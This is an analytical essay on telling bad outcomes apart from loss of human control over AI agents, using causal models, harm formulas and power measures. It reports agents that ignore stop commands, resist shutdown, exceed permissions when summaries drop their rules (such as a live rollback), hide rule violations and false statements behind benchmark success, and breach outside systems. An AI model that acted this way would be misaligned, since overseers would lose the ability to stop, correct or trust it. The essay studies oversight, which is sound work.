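# Bad outcomes and loss of human control over AI agents: how to tell them apart

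## The question, and the causal ideas needed to answer it

An AI agent is a program, usually with a language model at its core, that carries out a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or placing orders. People who deploy agents usually keep some way of stepping in. The person who watches an agent and may step in is the *overseer*, and an *intervention* is anything the overseer does to change what the agent does next, such as stopping it, correcting it, taking over or cutting its access. "Loss of control" usually refers to a feared breakdown of this arrangement, but people also use the term for many things that go wrong while the arrangement is working as intended.

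The International AI Safety Report, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) quotes it, defines control as being able to watch over an AI system, and to correct or stop it when it does something unwanted. That definition is a reasonable start. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) found that even works that discuss loss of control at length often don't define control. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) found similar confusion around law and technical standards, where writers use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. The confusion probably persists partly because, in the cases people imagine first, the AI both disobeys and causes damage. It helps to consider an example in which it does only one of these.

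### Four runs of one job

The rest of the discussion uses one invented example throughout. An agent is overwriting 1,000 customer records, one by one, with cleaned-up versions. After record 400, the overseer sends a stop command.

- **Run 1.** The agent halts at once. But it has already overwritten record 212, which was the only copy of that customer's data, and the data are gone.
- **Run 2.** The agent ignores the stop and finishes the job. Every record is right.
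- **Run 3.** The agent halts at record 700.
- **Run 4.** The agent halts at record 400, but it had already decided to halt there, so the stop changes nothing.

In runs 1 to 3 the agent would have finished all 1,000 records without the stop.

The *outcome* of a run is the result by which someone judges it good or bad. A table of outcome against control has four cells, and runs 1 and 2 fall into two of them.

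| | Control kept | Control lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Good outcome** | The agent heeds the stop and no data are lost | Run 2 |
| **Bad outcome** | Run 1 | The agent ignores the stop and destroys data |

When most people talk about control, they are thinking of the cells without a run number. If those were the only cases, we could use one word for both questions.

Runs 3 and 4 don't fit either column, and the problem is with the columns. In run 3, the agent responded to the stop, but only after overwriting another 300 records. The stop still spared 300 others, so neither "kept" nor "lost" describes the whole run. In run 4, the agent halted when the overseer sent a stop, which would look like perfect obedience to anyone watching, but it would have halted anyway. Someone could reasonably say that the overseer got the halt they wanted, or that the overseer did nothing. To classify these runs, we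 first need to define what it means for a stop to change something.

### The example as a causal model

A *structural causal model* is a set of equations, one for each variable, saying how other variables fix its value. In *Introduction to Probabilities Graphs and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of the book *Causality* (2009), the computer scientist Judea Pearl treats each equation as a separate mechanism, which someone could alter while leaving the others alone. The record job needs three:

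$$C = w$$

$$N = p \ \text{ if } C = 0, \qquad N = \min(p, r) \ \text{ if } C = 1$$

$$Y = 1 \ \text{ if } N \geq k, \qquad Y = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

$C$ is 1 if the overseer sends the stop and 0 if not. $N$ is the number of records the agent overwrites. $Y$ is 1 if the run destroys data that exist nowhere else. The small letters are background facts, which the model takes as given:

- $w$ is 1 if the overseer has seen something worrying by record 400, and 0 if not;
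- $p$ is the record at which the agent would finish if left alone;
- $r$ is the record at which it would halt on receiving a stop;
- $k$ is the position of the only copy, if there is one.

In run 1, $p$ is 1,000, $r$ is 400 and $k$ is 212, so $N$ is 400 and $Y$ is 1. In run 2, the agent ignores stops, so $r$ is 1,000. In run 3, $r$ is 700. $p$ is the same in every run except run 4, where it is 400.

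Intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a fixed value while leaving the other equations unchanged (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Pearl writes this as $do(C = 1)$. In the example, $do(C = 1)$ replaces $C = w$ with $C = 1$, so the stop goes out whether or not the overseer saw anything. A timer that sends a stop at record 400 of every run would have this effect.

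It might seem that logs would do just as well, since they record what happened after each stop. They don't, because overseers send stops for reasons. Suppose the agent does this job 1,000 times, on 1,000 different sets of records, and that any only copy always sits among the first 400. In 100 of the runs the overseer sees something worrying and sends a stop. Of those 100 runs, 60 have destroyed an only copy. Of the other 900, 9 have. So the logs show data loss in 60% of the runs with a stop and 1% of the runs without, and a hasty reader might conclude that stops destroy data. Now impose a stop on all 1,000 runs. The losses come to 69, or 6.9%. Impose silence on all 1,000 and the losses are the same 69, because the damage always comes before record 400. In symbols:

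$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = 1) = 0.60, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid C = 0) = 0.01$$

$$P(Y = 1 \mid do(C = 1)) = P(Y = 1 \mid do(C = 0)) = 0.069$$

When we observe that an overseer sent a stop, we have evidence about whatever led the overseer to send it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains for variables in general. If someone imposes a stop on every run, we can't infer such causes from it.

The difference also matters for defining obedience. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, model a single shutdown command, with $H = 0$ for the human's request to shut down and $S = 0$ for the shutdown itself. They call an agent obedient if $P(S = 0 \mid do(H = 0)) = 1$, meaning that the agent is certain to shut down when the command is imposed. They also give a weaker version, which covers only requests that the human would actually make. An agent that obeys a stop command whenever its overseer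 might in practice give one, but would ignore it at any other time, meets the weaker condition and fails the stronger one. The failure would not show up in logs of the agent's ordinary work.

### What the stop did in run 1

To find out what the stop did in a single run, we need a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened in that run, from the same point, if the overseer had not sent the stop. Averages over many runs are not enough to determine this. The continuation without the stop is the *comparison run*. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, writes $Y_x(u)$ for the value $Y$ would have had in situation $u$ if $X$ had been $x$, where $u$ stands for all the background facts. Computing this value takes three steps.

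1. Use what is known about the run to fix the background facts. In run 1 the overseer sent a stop, the agent halted at 400 when it would otherwise have gone on to 1,000, and the data in record 212 are gone. So $w$ is 1, $p$ is 1,000, $r$ is 400 and $k$ is 212.
2. Replace the equation $C = w$ with $C = 0$.
3. Solve the remaining equations. $N$ is now 1,000, and $Y$ is still 1.

Had the overseer stayed silent, the agent would have overwritten 600 more records, and the customer's data would be just as gone.

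That calculation uses a value for $p$ that is not in any log; the example stipulates that it is 1,000. Runs 1 and 4 can leave the same trace, a stop after record 400 and a halt at record 400, but if $p$ is 400, the stop made no difference. The trace is then compatible with any $r$ from 400 upwards, so run 4 is no evidence about whether the agent obeys stops. Pearl's chapter illustrates the general point with two models that produce identical statistics but assign probabilities of zero and one to the same claim about what would have happened to a particular individual under different treatment. Even plentiful data on what happened can leave this kind of question open, because answering it takes some knowledge of the mechanism.

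The comparison run lets us separate two things that "the stop worked" might mean. The *later states* are the condition of the agent and its surroundings at each moment after the intervention. The *state effect* of an intervention is the difference between the later states with it and the later states without it. The *outcome effect* is the difference it makes to the outcome. The table below uses the number of overwritten records to represent the later states. This leaves out much, including log entries, time spent and whatever the agent did after halting, but it is enough here.

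| Run | Overwritten with the stop | Overwritten without it | State effect | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1,000 | 600 fewer | None: the data in record 212 are gone either way |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | None | None: every record is right either way |
| 3 | 700 | 1,000 | 300 fewer | Depends on what records 701 to 1,000 held |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | None | None |

In run 1 the stop saved 600 records from being overwritten, but not record 212. Suppose instead that record 812 had held the only copy of the customer's data. The overseer sends the same stop, the agent halts in the same place, and the state effect is still 600 records, but the stop now saves the customer's data. Only $k$, a fact about the database, has changed. The outcome effect is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent obeys a stop, because it depends on where the damage lies as well as on the agent's response.

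### Why the two questions need separate answers

In practice, too, a high risk of a bad outcome doesn't always mean that stepping in would help. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied automated overseers, programs that watch an agent and decide whether to let it continue, hand the task to an expert, or quit. They replayed agent runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household, up to a chosen point and then tried every option from there. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best choice 46% of the time and quitting was best 48% of the time, so a high risk score was almost no use for judging whether an expert would help. When they trained the overseer to predict the value of an intervention instead of the chance of failure, and changed nothing else, its average shortfall from the best available choice dropped from 0.51 to 0.09.

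People who treat the two questions as one fix the wrong thing. Someone who counts every failure as lost control will look at run 1 and want a more obedient agent. But the agent in run 1 did exactly what the overseer asked, immediately, and a more obedient one would have destroyed record 212 just the same. A backup would have helped, or a rule that the agent must ask before it overwrites an only copy. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after committing an irreversible action. An earlier warning would have helped too. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the capacity to intervene depends on understanding when action is needed as well as on having the causal influence to act. The overseer in run 1 had that influence all along but used it 188 records too late. These repairs change the set-up around the agent,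 which fits what *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) found across 695 documented incidents. What people could know, see, stop and undo depended on how someone had deployed the agent, and not on which model it ran on.

Run 2 needs a different repair, but someone who counts every success as control won't notice that it needs one. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested real agents in a situation close to run 2. The agents carried out a harmless, read-only health check on a server, and a halt notice arrived after their first or second command. Agents using two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, didn't stop in any of 40 runs. In half of those runs, the notice arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but carried on. Scoring these runs by outcome would have shown nothing wrong. Not all agents behave this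 way, since Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs on the same set-up, but finding this difference between models requires sending a halt and checking whether the agent stops.

There is some evidence against the obvious repair for run 2, which is to word the command more firmly. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models resisted shutdown more often when the command was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that outrank the user's, than when it was in the user's message. The same work distinguishes telling a model to stop from halting the ordinary software around it, for instance by revoking a credential. In the equations above, telling the model to stop is $do(C = 1)$, whose effect depends on $r$, and halting the software is $do(N = 400)$, which sets $N$ regardless of $r$. Munirathinam compared the two and found that a program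 that cut the agent off when the halt signal appeared stopped all 120 runs, across six models, against 23% on the same task when stopping was up to the agent.

A tally of successes can hide other failures besides ignored stop commands. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) used an AI judge to rescore customer-service runs that a standard benchmark had counted as successes. Depending on the model and the type of task, 27% to 78% of those successes concealed a violation, such as a broken company rule or a false statement to the customer. These violations are failures of conduct that involve no stop command, and whether they count as a loss of control depends on what control is.

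There are four main accounts of what it means to control an AI agent. On the simplest, an overseer has control if they can reliably get the results they set out to get, which is roughly the definition Chin and colleagues propose. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) instead defines control by permissions, so an overseer has control as long as the agent does only what it is authorized to do. On the causal account, which comes with formal measures of influence, control depends on how much the overseer's interventions change what happens next. The fourth account is based on responsibility, and requires a person who can be held responsible for what the agent does. That person needs at least some of the causal power, knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions that *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires of an effective overseer.

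## Control judged by results: harm avoided and goals reached

The basic case for judging control by results is that people want control over an agent because of what might happen without it. Nobody would pay someone to watch a database job that could not go wrong. Results are also hard to fake, which is a practical reason to judge by them. A company can install a stop button, train staff to press it and document the arrangement for an auditor, and the button may still never prevent anything. *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns of an "illusion of human control", where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means. Counting the harms would expose this even if a review of the procedures did not.

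Some people who judge control by results think overseers have control to the extent that they limit harm, while others think it depends on how far overseers reach their goals, whatever those are.

### What official texts count as loss of control

Most official definitions of loss of control don't mention damage, although governments care about AI agents largely because of the damage they could do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risk that people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, similarly defines it as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain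 or stop an autonomous AI system.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a stricter definition. It reserves the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible", as quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). The 2025 edition required only that there be "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still uses. Under these definitions, a case is severe if control would be very hard to regain, regardless of how much damage follows. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that even irreversible cases would vary in severity and would not all end in catastrophe.

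The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the measures meant to control them, from passive loss, in which people gradually lose control by relying too heavily on AI. The overseer of the record job would lose control passively if they stopped reading the warnings after a hundred runs without problems. That might do no damage for years, so anyone who waits for damage would notice the loss of control late.

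The choice of definition affects what people conclude about real systems. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. In September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. Over the summer, agents that OpenAI was evaluating had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. New events explain part of the difference between the two judgements, but the wording of the definitions probably explains some of it too. People halted the incident, so it is easier to describe it as a case where they could not reliably constrain the agents than as one where regaining control was extremely costly or impossible.

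California's SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025, does mention damage. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law specifically for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, within 15 days according to a California State Senate press release. These incidents include "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury", according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The legislators treated the loss and the injury as two different things, since "causing death or bodily injury" would be redundant if loss of control simply meant a harmful result. Under this category, a developer has to report only when both occur.

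A regulator has good reasons to require an injury as well as a loss of control. A hospital or a court can confirm when an injury happened and to whom without seeing the developer's logs. It is mostly the developer who knows whether a model was out of control for forty minutes one night, and the developer has reasons to say that it wasn't. Requiring an injury also spares the emergency office many reports about agents that ignored a stop command and did nothing worse. But it means the state first learns of a problem in this category after someone has been hurt, while the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains that governments need these reports to step in before an incident grows into a catastrophe.

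Researchers and engineers come closer than legislators to defining control by its results. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, judges how effective oversight is by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harms. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) describes loss of control as a model departing so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent or contain undesired outcomes. Barrett and colleagues go furthest, using a method from safety-critical industries called STAMP, in which engineers first set safety constraints, the bounds within which a system has to stay. If a system that has controls ends up outside those bounds, it is because somebody or something lost control of it.

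If the constraint is that the job must never overwrite an only copy, run 1 is a loss of control even though the agent halted at once, because it had already destroyed record 212. In STAMP, control belongs to the whole system of people, rules and software, and that system did lose control of the customer's data. Calling the run a loss of control is misleading only if readers take it to mean that the agent disobeyed.

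Run 2 is harder for the harm version. The agent ignored the stop, but every record came out right, so there is no harm to count. Barrett and colleagues report one possible solution, due to Gomez, which is to treat losing control of an AI as a psychological harm in itself, regardless of what follows. That gives the right answer for run 2, but we would need to know already that the overseer lost control, so we can't use it to find out. A better reply uses the word "likelihood" in the Dagstuhl definition, since an agent that ignores stops will probably do damage in some other run where the stop is needed. I think this is the best form of the harm version, but it no longer judges run 2 by its own result.

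### Harm needs a comparison too

The appeal of harm to a regulator was that anyone can see it. An injury may be plain to see, but whether the agent caused it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), show how much this matters with an example from medicine. A disease kills half of the people who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Among 100 patients, the two work out like this:

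| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Live, and would have lived untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Live, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Total deaths | 20 | 20 |

Both treatments leave 20 people dead, so counting deaths can't distinguish them. But treatment 2 kills ten people who would have been fine without it, and doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for that reason.

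Richens and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let $a$ be the action someone took, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome, and $U$ a measure of how well off the affected person is. Let $\bar{a}$ be a default action to compare with. The harm is then

$$h(a, x, y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}$$

The formula averages, over each outcome $y^*$ that the default action might have produced, the amount by which the person would have been better off, counting cases where they would have been worse off as zero. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, a death after treatment 2 has a harm of 0.5, because half of the people who die after it would otherwise have lived, while a death after treatment 1 has a harm of 0. Averaged over all patients, including survivors, the harm is 0.1 for treatment 2 and 0 for treatment 1. The corresponding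 benefits are 0.4 and 0.3, so the benefit minus the harm is 0.3 for both, which equals the improvement in survival from 50% to 80%.

The same arithmetic applies to overseers. If 50 of 100 jobs would destroy data without oversight, two overseers could each reduce that number to 20 in different ways. One prevents 30 losses and causes none, while the other prevents 40 but ruins ten jobs that would have gone fine, for example by stopping the agent halfway through writing a file. A measure based only on the reduction in harm would give both overseers the same score.

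Judging people by raw results also gives them bad incentives. In another example from Richens and colleagues, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice that may lose money whatever the assistant does. If the assistant's objective penalizes variance in her returns, it never makes a clever trade that would add a guaranteed $10. If the penalty is large enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses that would have happened anyway. An overseer whose employer counts only damaged records has a similar reason to stop healthy jobs.

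The formula also requires choosing a default. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo for judging whether a medicine did harm, and standard clinical practice for judging whether a doctor was negligent. In run 1, if the default is to leave record 212 alone, the agent did the customer serious harm. If the default is the company's old clean-up script, and that script would also have overwritten the record without a backup, the agent did no harm. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the run and still disagree about whether its outcome was bad in the sense that matters for blaming the agent.

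These comparisons remove only the agent's action, while the comparison run from the previous section removes the overseer's stop. A claim that loss of control caused an injury requires both kinds of comparison, because it depends on what the agent did to the victim and on what a working stop would have changed.

### Control as setting and getting goals

Chin and colleagues raise a different objection, that avoiding harm is only one of the things people want. In their example, a farmer who cannot cook goes hungry after a great harvest, so power over the land is not enough. They define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and "not a foregone conclusion", and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a state of the world that someone wants, or a set of states any of which would satisfy them. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever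 we do, and someone who wins the lottery without cheating did not control the draw.

They then set out four requirements. The overseer must be able to set goals and change them later. There must also be a working control loop, in which someone or something repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. In run 1 the loop failed at sensing, because the overseer saw nothing worrying until record 400, by which time record 212 had gone.

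Another requirement is *requisite variety*, an idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. Anyone pursuing a goal needs enough different responses to deal with whatever can get in the way. In Chin and colleagues' example, a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks variety, and so does a thermostat that measures the temperature once a year. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, since a powerful heater doesn't help if it is configured never to run at full power. The overseer of the record job can send a stop or stay silent, which is enough variety to deal with an agent that is about to overwrite the only copy of a record, but not with one that has already done so, when the useful response would be to restore the record. Even a company with backups may lack the variety in practice, if nobody on the night shift has permission to use them.

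The last requirement is that the goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company needs its drivers to want to arrive on time, even though it doesn't tell them how to steer. This requirement can conflict with variety. An agent that must ask before every overwrite will stay closer to its overseer's goals but will be worse at handling anything unexpected by itself.

On this account, an overseer is in control if they have a method with a high chance of success, so they can be in control and still miss a goal. In run 1 the overseer had no such method for protecting the customer's data, because the warning came 188 records late and there was no backup. They did control whether the agent continued past record 400. Chin and colleagues allow for someone to control one goal but not another, even when one serves the other.

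In Run 2, the overseer wanted correct records and got them. Chin and colleagues would accept some results of this sort as control, since they say that people might keep control of what they care about without having direct control over AI systems. But they also require that people can change their goals. When the overseer sent the stop, they set a new goal, that the agent halt at record 400, and had no way of achieving it. They therefore achieved the old goal but lost control of the new one. This conclusion seems right to me, and reaching it is a clear advantage over counting harms. However, it weakens the idea that control is about results, because the goal that makes the difference is "the agent halts when I tell it to", and checking whether someone can reliably achieve that means checking what their commands do.

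### Counting what an overseer could bring about

Chin and colleagues do not quantify how much control someone has. Other researchers have proposed formulas for this, mostly as objectives for AI agents meant to protect people's power, but the formulas can also describe what an overseer is able to do.

The best known is *empowerment*, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, describe it as the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow. Channel capacity is a measure from communication theory of how much information a sender can get through a line. Here the person is the sender, and the world is at the other end:

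$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{\pi} I(A; S')$$

$A$ is the person's action, $S'$ is the state that results, and $\pi$ gives the probability that the person picks each action. $I(A; S')$ is the mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state.

Suppose an overseer has a button with four settings that have distinguishable effects: the agent carries on, slows down, pauses or halts. If the overseer picks each setting a quarter of the time, someone who doesn't know the setting has $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits of uncertainty about the effect. Knowing the setting removes all of it, so the empowerment is 2 bits. If all four settings had the same effect, there would be no uncertainty to remove, and the empowerment would be 0 bits.

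Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this number has no clear meaning in terms of goals, which they take to be a key part of power. Their alternative counts, roughly, how many goals a person could attain:

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

$C_g$ is the probability that person $h$ would attain goal $g$ if they had that goal (the full version gives less weight to goals that take longer). The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, with a recommended value of 2. Someone who can choose between four goals and be sure of attaining any of them scores $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Empowerment and the goal-based measure give different results when effects are unreliable. Suppose one overseer chooses between two certain results, while another chooses between two coin tosses, each with two possible results of its own. Empowerment is 1 bit for both,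 since the choice settles one yes-or-no question. On the goal-based measure, the overseer with certain results still has 1 bit, but the one with the coin tosses has $\log_2(4 \times 0.5^2) = 0$ bits. The goal-based measure also uses a model of how people really behave, so an overseer who is too tired or too badly informed to choose the right setting has less power than the available settings alone would imply.

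Neither measure by itself separates effects that matter from effects that don't. If four settings change only the colour of a progress bar, their empowerment is 2 bits, twice that of a stop command that always works. The goal-based measure can avoid this because a goal is a set of states, and we can define the sets so that colour doesn't affect which states belong to them. But then someone has to decide which differences matter, and the number of bits depends on that decision.

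For the record job, suppose we consider only two goals just after record 400, that the agent halts there and that it finishes the job. In run 1 the overseer could have achieved either, which gives 1 bit. In run 2 the agent was going to finish no matter what the overseer did, which gives 0 bits. So these measures rank run 1 higher, even though it had the worse outcome. They also reflect what went wrong in run 1. If we add the goal that record 212 survives, it adds nothing to the sum, because the overseer had no chance of achieving it once the agent had overwritten that record.

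### Luck, and what "reliably" rules out

The most obvious objection to judging control by results is that luck affects results. The stop in run 1 would have saved an only copy at record 812, but it seems wrong for an overseer's control to depend on where a row happens to sit in a database. Likewise, the agent in run 2 may have been lucky that nothing in the last 600 records could go wrong.

Chin and colleagues have a reply. They require people to achieve their goals reliably, and that reliability "must not be achievable by random chance alone". On this view, we should judge the arrangement over many runs. Suppose every job contains one record that has no other copy, and it is equally likely to be any of the 1,000. Halting the agent immediately at record 400 saves that record 60% of the time, while saying nothing never saves it. Run 1 is then among the other 40%, and whether the overseer had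 control of the data depends on whether 60% is good enough. Chin and colleagues leave that threshold to whoever sets the goal. An overseer who wanted 95% would have to halt the agent by record 50.

I find this convincing for run 1 but less so for run 2, where the good result need not be luck. An agent could do this job a thousand times, get every record right and ignore every stop. Its results would be reliable, but the definition's other condition, that the goal must not be a foregone conclusion, counts against the overseer's control. Correct records were not a foregone conclusion when the company chose this agent, since a worse one would have made mistakes, so the company can claim some control over the result. By record 400, they were a foregone conclusion. The records would have come out right whether or not the overseer sent a stop, so the agent's reliability does not add to the overseer's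 control.

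## Control as keeping the agent within its permissions

On the permission account, the *operator*, meaning the person or company that deploys an agent, loses control when the agent does something outside its permissions, whether or not it hurts anyone. Run 1 of the record job was therefore a failure but not a loss of control, because the company had authorised the agent to overwrite all 1,000 records, including record 212. If the agent had also tidied the billing database without permission, it would have been out of control even if it made no mistakes and the accounts department was pleased with the result.

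### What counts as crossing the boundary

*The Missing Boundary*, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, states the account formally. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment at step $t$, $a_t$ the action the agent takes, and $\mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t)$ the set of actions that the operator authorises in that state. Let $\Delta(s_t, a_t)$ be the change that the action makes outside the agent. A run is a loss of control if, at some step,

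$$a_t \notin \mathcal{A}_{\text{auth}}(s_t) \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta(s_t, a_t) \neq \emptyset$$

and no safeguard interrupts the change. An agent that considers deleting a database, or even announces that it is about to, does not meet this definition. Neither does one that tries and runs into an access check.

Every run in the study ends in one of three ways. In a *safe* ending, the agent finishes the job, correctly reports that something is blocking it, or asks the operator for help, all without unauthorised effects. In a *non-material failure*, the agent doesn't get the job done but stays within its permissions. The third is loss of control. The label "non-material" is unfortunate, since it means only that the agent stayed within its permissions. Run 1 would count as a non-material failure even though the customer lost their data.

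Counting failures separately from loss of control can change which agent looks better. In the study's main experiment, MiniMax M2.7 looks better if only safe endings are compared, since it reached one in 60% of its runs, against 48% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. But 25% of MiniMax's runs ended in loss of control, against 19% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had fewer safe endings because a third of its runs were failures within bounds, against 15% of MiniMax's.

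Because the definition requires a real effect, it also excludes a lot of bad conduct. In about 31% of the runs in that experiment, the agent skipped a check, a confirmation or a wait that its instructions required, yet only 16% of the runs counted as losses of control. An AI judge that could read the operator's full policy also classified every run. It disagreed with the formal definition in 5.5% of cases, mostly because it treated skipped steps as losses of control. The judge was arguably not always wrong, since an agent that skips a required confirmation has already stopped doing what its operator asked, even if the environment gave it nothing forbidden to do next.

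### When the rule drops out of the agent's context

A language model can work only with the text in its *context*, which has a limited length. When a long job exceeds that limit, the software around the agent replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary naturally covers what the agent has done and what remains, but it can easily leave out what the agent must not do, and the job will still seem to make sense without those restrictions.

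*The Missing Boundary* tested this implication on five models in 1,800 runs across 16 simulated workplaces, with tasks ranging from sorting email to paying refunds. In 1,200 of those runs, across six of the workplaces, it independently varied three conditions: whether the agent was under pressure such as a deadline, whether a summary had dropped the operator's constraints, and whether the environment offered a forbidden action that would work. The agent always had a permitted way to proceed. Each rate of loss of control in the table is based on 300 runs.

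| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| **Constraints in context** | 0% | 9.3% |
| **Constraints missing** | 0% | 55% |

The zeros are less informative than they look, because an agent can't take a forbidden action that the environment doesn't offer. The useful comparison is between 9.3% and 55%. Pressure had a smaller effect. When the constraints were missing and a forbidden action was available, it raised the rate from 49% to 61%, though it lowered MiniMax's rate slightly.

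The researchers then tested agents in the ten other workplaces under pressure, with the constraints missing from the context and a forbidden action available. Loss of control occurred in 62% of 250 runs, ranging from 30% for Tencent's own Hy4 preview to 92% for MiniMax. When they repeated all 250 runs with the constraints back in the context and the same forbidden actions still available, the rate fell to 0%.

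In one of the tasks, an agent had to inspect a failed software deployment and plan a return to the previous version. Its instructions included "Do not execute a production rollback or change live traffic" and a requirement to wait for the person in charge if a trial run failed. The trial failed. When the summary kept these instructions, the agent asked the person in charge for a decision. The same model rolled back the live system when the summary included only the goal, the failed trial and the fact that a direct rollback was available.

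Compaction alone did not lead agents to cross the boundary. In four workplaces, agents working from a summary that preserved the constraints never crossed it in 100 runs, while agents whose summaries omitted the constraints crossed it in 87% of runs. The 87% figure reuses runs from the 62% experiment, in the four workplaces with the highest rates, so only the result for summaries that preserved the constraints is new.

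These results make a good case for keeping prohibitions in a part of the context that is never summarised. They don't establish that a visible rule is enough. In the first six workplaces, agents that could read the rules broke them in 28 of 300 runs, and the 0% rate in the other ten may partly reflect temptations that were easier to resist. The experiments also show that an operator can lose control, in the permission sense, of an agent that shares the operator's goal and has met no malicious instruction. The operator's authorisation never changed during a run, but the agent no longer had the text that stated it.

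### How often agents try, and how often they get through

A rate like 62% combines what the agent tries with what its surroundings allow. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two. The model treats a run as a series of attempts, up to some limit, or *budget*. At each attempt the agent may finish the job within its permissions, stop safely, escape its scope (produce an effect outside its permissions) or carry on. A *hazard* is the probability that one of these endings happens at a given attempt, if the run has lasted that long. For escape,

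$$e = a \times b$$

where $a$ is the probability that the agent attempts something out of scope and $b$ is the probability that such an attempt takes effect.

In one study that Bouke re-expresses in these terms, an agent attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs, and the actions took effect in 41%. So $b$ is 0.41 / 0.82, or 0.5, which means the environment let through half of what the agent tried. These rates are per run, so they only approximate the hazards, which are per attempt. In another study, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs (92%), but the action took effect in only 3, so $b$ is about 0.13. If the two studies had published only the final rates, 41% and 12%, readers might well have thought the second agent was better behaved, even though it attempted prohibited actions in more of its runs.

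In the Tencent experiments where a forbidden action was available, the action always worked, so $b$ was 1 and the drop from 62% to 0% came entirely from $a$. Outside a simulation, $a$ and $b$ are harder to separate. Bouke warns that $a$ is not a fixed trait of the agent, because what the agent attempts depends on the tools it finds and on which of its earlier attempts failed.

The other endings matter because they compete with escape. If the hazards stay constant, the probability of an escape within $K$ attempts is

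$$F_E(K) = \frac{e}{h}\left[1 - (1 - h)^K\right]$$

where $h$ is the sum of the hazards of all the endings. Suppose an agent has a job that it can't finish within its permissions, and at each attempt it has a 2% chance of escaping and a 2% chance of giving up safely. Then $h$ is 0.04. Within 10 attempts it escapes 17% of the time, and within 50 attempts 44%. With no limit, the figure approaches 50%, because the agent is equally likely to end either way. If someone trains the agent to give up more readily, so that the chance of a safe stop is 6%, the long-run figure falls to 25%, although the chance of escaping at each attempt is still 2%.

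There is some evidence that impossible tasks make agents more likely to exceed their permissions. Before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, they improvised an unauthorised message board. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in their evaluation, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

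An evaluation can also lose information by recording too little. At a limit of 10 attempts, the agent with the 2% hazards escapes in 17% of runs, stops safely in another 17%, and is still trying in the remaining 66%. An evaluator who records everything except escape and success as failure would report 83% failures. That figure would not show whether the agent gives up when it should, or that most of the runs had not ended and many of them would have led to an escape if the evaluator had allowed more attempts.

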